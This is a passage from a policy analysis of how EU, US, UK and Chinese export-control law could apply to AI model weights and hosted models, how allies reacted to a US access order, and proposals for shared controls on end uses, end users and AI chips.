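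Article 4 covers "production, test or analytical equipment" for developing military items, but it is unclear whether a model counts as equipment, and a court would have to decide. The drafters probably had machines in mind. But a model that calculates the stresses on a wing does the work of analytical equipment, so officials could reasonably argue that it counts.

It is also doubtful whether China counts as a country under an embargo. The regulation covers embargoes that the Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has formally adopted. The EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 declaration by European leaders, and a French company could argue that this declaration does not meet the definition.

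If the company only suspects a covered use, it can send the weights without a licence under French law, but an Italian company would need one.

Article 5, on surveillance, would rarely apply to a general-purpose model, because such a model isn't specially designed for covert surveillance. If the company had trained a version to pick out dissidents in intercepted calls, Article 5 might cover that version, even without an embargo.

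France could close most of these gaps alone by putting model weights on a national list under Article 9. If the Netherlands alone listed them, the French company would need a licence under Article 10 only if French officials notified it, so one cautious member state cannot stop a sale from another.

The laboratory might instead download an open model and hire the company's engineers to adapt it. The regulation defines technical assistance broadly enough to include this work, but Article 8 controls only assistance with listed items. The engineers would therefore not need a licence under Article 8, even if the laboratory was building a nuclear weapon, unless they worked in one of the seven member states that have extended the rule to unlisted items. Section 744.6 of the American rules would require US persons to get a licence for the same work.

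Article 8 could apply to the answers of a hosted model. Technical assistance includes advice given by electronic means, so a model's explanation of how to run a listed machine tool may count as assistance with a listed item. Article 8 would apply only if the company hosting the model knew, or had been told by officials, that the machine was for a prohibited use. It is also unsettled whether an automatic answer counts as assistance from the company.

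The hardest question is whether Article 4 covers published material. Article 8 exempts the transfer of information in the public domain, as defined in notes to Annex I. Article 4 contains no such exemption, and it is unclear whether those notes, which are attached to a list of controlled items, also exempt items that are not on the list.

If the French company planned to publish its weights and officials informed it that the laboratory was waiting to use them for a nerve agent, the company would need a licence on a literal reading of the rules, because publication makes the software available to people outside the EU. The company would reply that export controls do not apply to what anyone can obtain. American law is clearer because it exempts published software.

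The same wording does not settle whether remote use counts as an export. A company that lets foreigners query its model arguably makes software available to them in electronic form, although they never receive a copy. European officials therefore have a better argument for controlling remote use than the Commerce Department had under the American definition of an export. The regulation's preamble suggests common interpretations for transmissions to a cloud but does not supply one.

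British and Chinese law could cover more. The UK's end-user control could stop even the newspaper translation if the laboratory belonged to the Chinese armed forces and officials had informed the exporter. China's catch-all covers anything that might endanger national interests, so Beijing probably has the power to stop Moonshot exporting its next model.

### How allies took the June order

European politicians read the order as a warning about dependence on the United States. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects reactions from most of the likely French presidential candidates. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral. Édouard Philippe said AI infrastructure was as essential as electricity and that others could switch it off. Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A spokesperson for the European Commission said the episode showed why Europe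 needed more technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejects the popular claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He attributes the nationality rule to the legal instrument officials used, not to any wish to cut off allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When they decided to compel the company, export control was the strongest power they could use immediately, and it distinguishes between US and foreign persons. Emergency economic powers would have required a threat from abroad and a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no law lets the government recall AI software as it can recall a drug.

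This explains the first letter well but the second less well. On 26 June officials could choose whom to exempt, and they restored access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions, perhaps because those were easiest to vet. To allies, though, the order now separated Americans from everyone else.

Christakis also accepts much of the criticism. The order shut out a French engineer defending a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal, and the government gave allies no notice. But he thinks the Europeans who want to do without such models would weaken their own defences by doing so. He adds that a credible warning about a dangerous model would have put European authorities under pressure to act too.

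CEPA expects allied governments to remember that the United States can use access to AI as leverage in foreign policy. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, consider how those governments can respond and compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

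Few countries could do the same with frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments instead store copies of open-weight models and keep enough chips to run them, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Hospitals and ministries could then switch to the stored model if an American service disappeared.

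That advice makes joint controls harder to agree on. The best fallback is currently a Chinese open model, and such models also weaken controls on American ones. An ally that has just bought chips to run a Chinese model has little reason to help the United States restrict it. American companies object as well. In July 2026, after reports that the government might limit access to Chinese open models, an association writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to keep them available. China could also end the supply by keeping its next models closed.

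### Agreements on uses and users

The most modest joint measure would be a Wassenaar statement on end uses of AI, like the one members adopted for unlisted items in 2003. No government appears to have proposed this publicly. Members would agree to require a licence when officials suspect that a model is meant for a named use, such as an attack on a power grid, without having to agree on a technical parameter. But Russia would have to consent, and China is not a member. The 2003 statement already covers models meant for use in the weapons of a country under an arms embargo. A new statement would add something only if it dropped the embargo condition or covered more uses, and members would find those changes the hardest to accept.

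The Australia Group could act more easily on the danger that models help people make chemical or biological weapons, because Russia is not a member and the group's catch-all clause already covers unlisted items for such weapons. Its participants could publish guidance on when a model's weights fall under that clause. The guidance would not cover the use of models for hacking.

Governments could also adopt a common list of end users. Again, there seems to be no official proposal for AI, though the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan already share a list of goods to keep from Russia. A list of end users would suit providers of hosted models, who can check a customer's name more easily than its purpose. Governments would have to share intelligence, and some would have to change their laws. The American Entity List restricts exports to named parties, but the EU's catch-all controls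 depend on how an item will be used, so the EU would need sanctions or new legislation to apply a list of names.

Front companies would evade a common list, as they evade national ones. Trade policy is another obstacle. The United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies during a trade truce with China, and allies may hesitate to adopt a list that Washington might soften in its next negotiation.

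Matching national controls have a better record. The United States introduced its 2022 chip controls largely alone, and allies later joined, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. For models, Woodward and Rogoyski want states that produce them and states that depend on them to agree on norms for continued access, with emergency exemptions for defenders. They also ask producers to publish their criteria for restrictions. The United States could combine matching controls with secure access for allies by exempting countries that adopt equivalent controls, as it did for quantum computers in 2024.

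US allies have little to control. Japan and the Netherlands make machines that chip factories need, but by a count that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. Even if every allied country adopted the same controls, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available online. China would have to join, and it has no obvious reason to do so while its open models are gaining users abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski say China might change its mind if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

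A more radical idea is to organise a regime by type of risk instead of type of weapon. The export control specialist Sibylle Bauer has suggested regimes with a common aim, such as preventing human rights violations or protecting civilians. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since its definition of a chemical weapon depends on what a chemical is for. A regime against severe cyberattacks could cover models, cloud services and technical help together, whereas the present regimes would divide AI among nuclear, chemical, missile and conventional uses.

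Members would first have to agree on the risk. EU governments resisted a similar approach when the Commission proposed controls based on "human security" in 2016, even though they have more in common with each other than the United States and China do. To apply a rule based on purpose, governments would also need evidence about each buyer, which they are reluctant to share. States could avoid a Russian veto by founding the regime without Russia, but a regime without China would have the same gap as matching controls.

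### An agreement on chips

Belfield proposes controlling the chips that developers need to train models. His Secure Chips Agreement would be modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet safety and security standards. A new International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance.

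The agreement would develop in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and inspectors carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could include a way to verify a chip's location.
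4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Only a few countries would have to join at first. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the main steps in making advanced chips. One to three companies dominate many of those steps, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state cannot get around the controls by stockpiling them.

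Belfield acknowledges the objections that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world into states that may have the chips and states that may not, and add to tension with China. He replies that existing controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. His reply on smuggling relied on assessments from before September 2024 that diversion was small. Epoch AI later estimated that diversion had reached the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, which undermines that reply. The estimate also strengthens the case for a registry and audits, which would make missing chips easier to notice.

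The uneven distribution of computing power is a further problem. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese developers nevertheless came within about three months of the best closed model by Raschka's measure, so limits on chips may have slowed them but did not keep them far behind. An even-handed agreement would also apply mainly to American data centres, and Washington would have to let an international agency check American developers.

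The agreement would affect future training and make it harder to run the largest models at scale, but it could not recall weights that developers have published. Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that his plan becomes much less attractive if better algorithms let developers train frontier models with far fewer chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that governments be able to halt all training above a set number of operations through production quotas, licences and limits built into the chips. This would work for both open and closed models, because it would prevent them from being trained. It would require the participation of both China and the United States, and hardware that manufacturers have yet to develop. The paper does not assume that governments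 are willing to adopt such a system.
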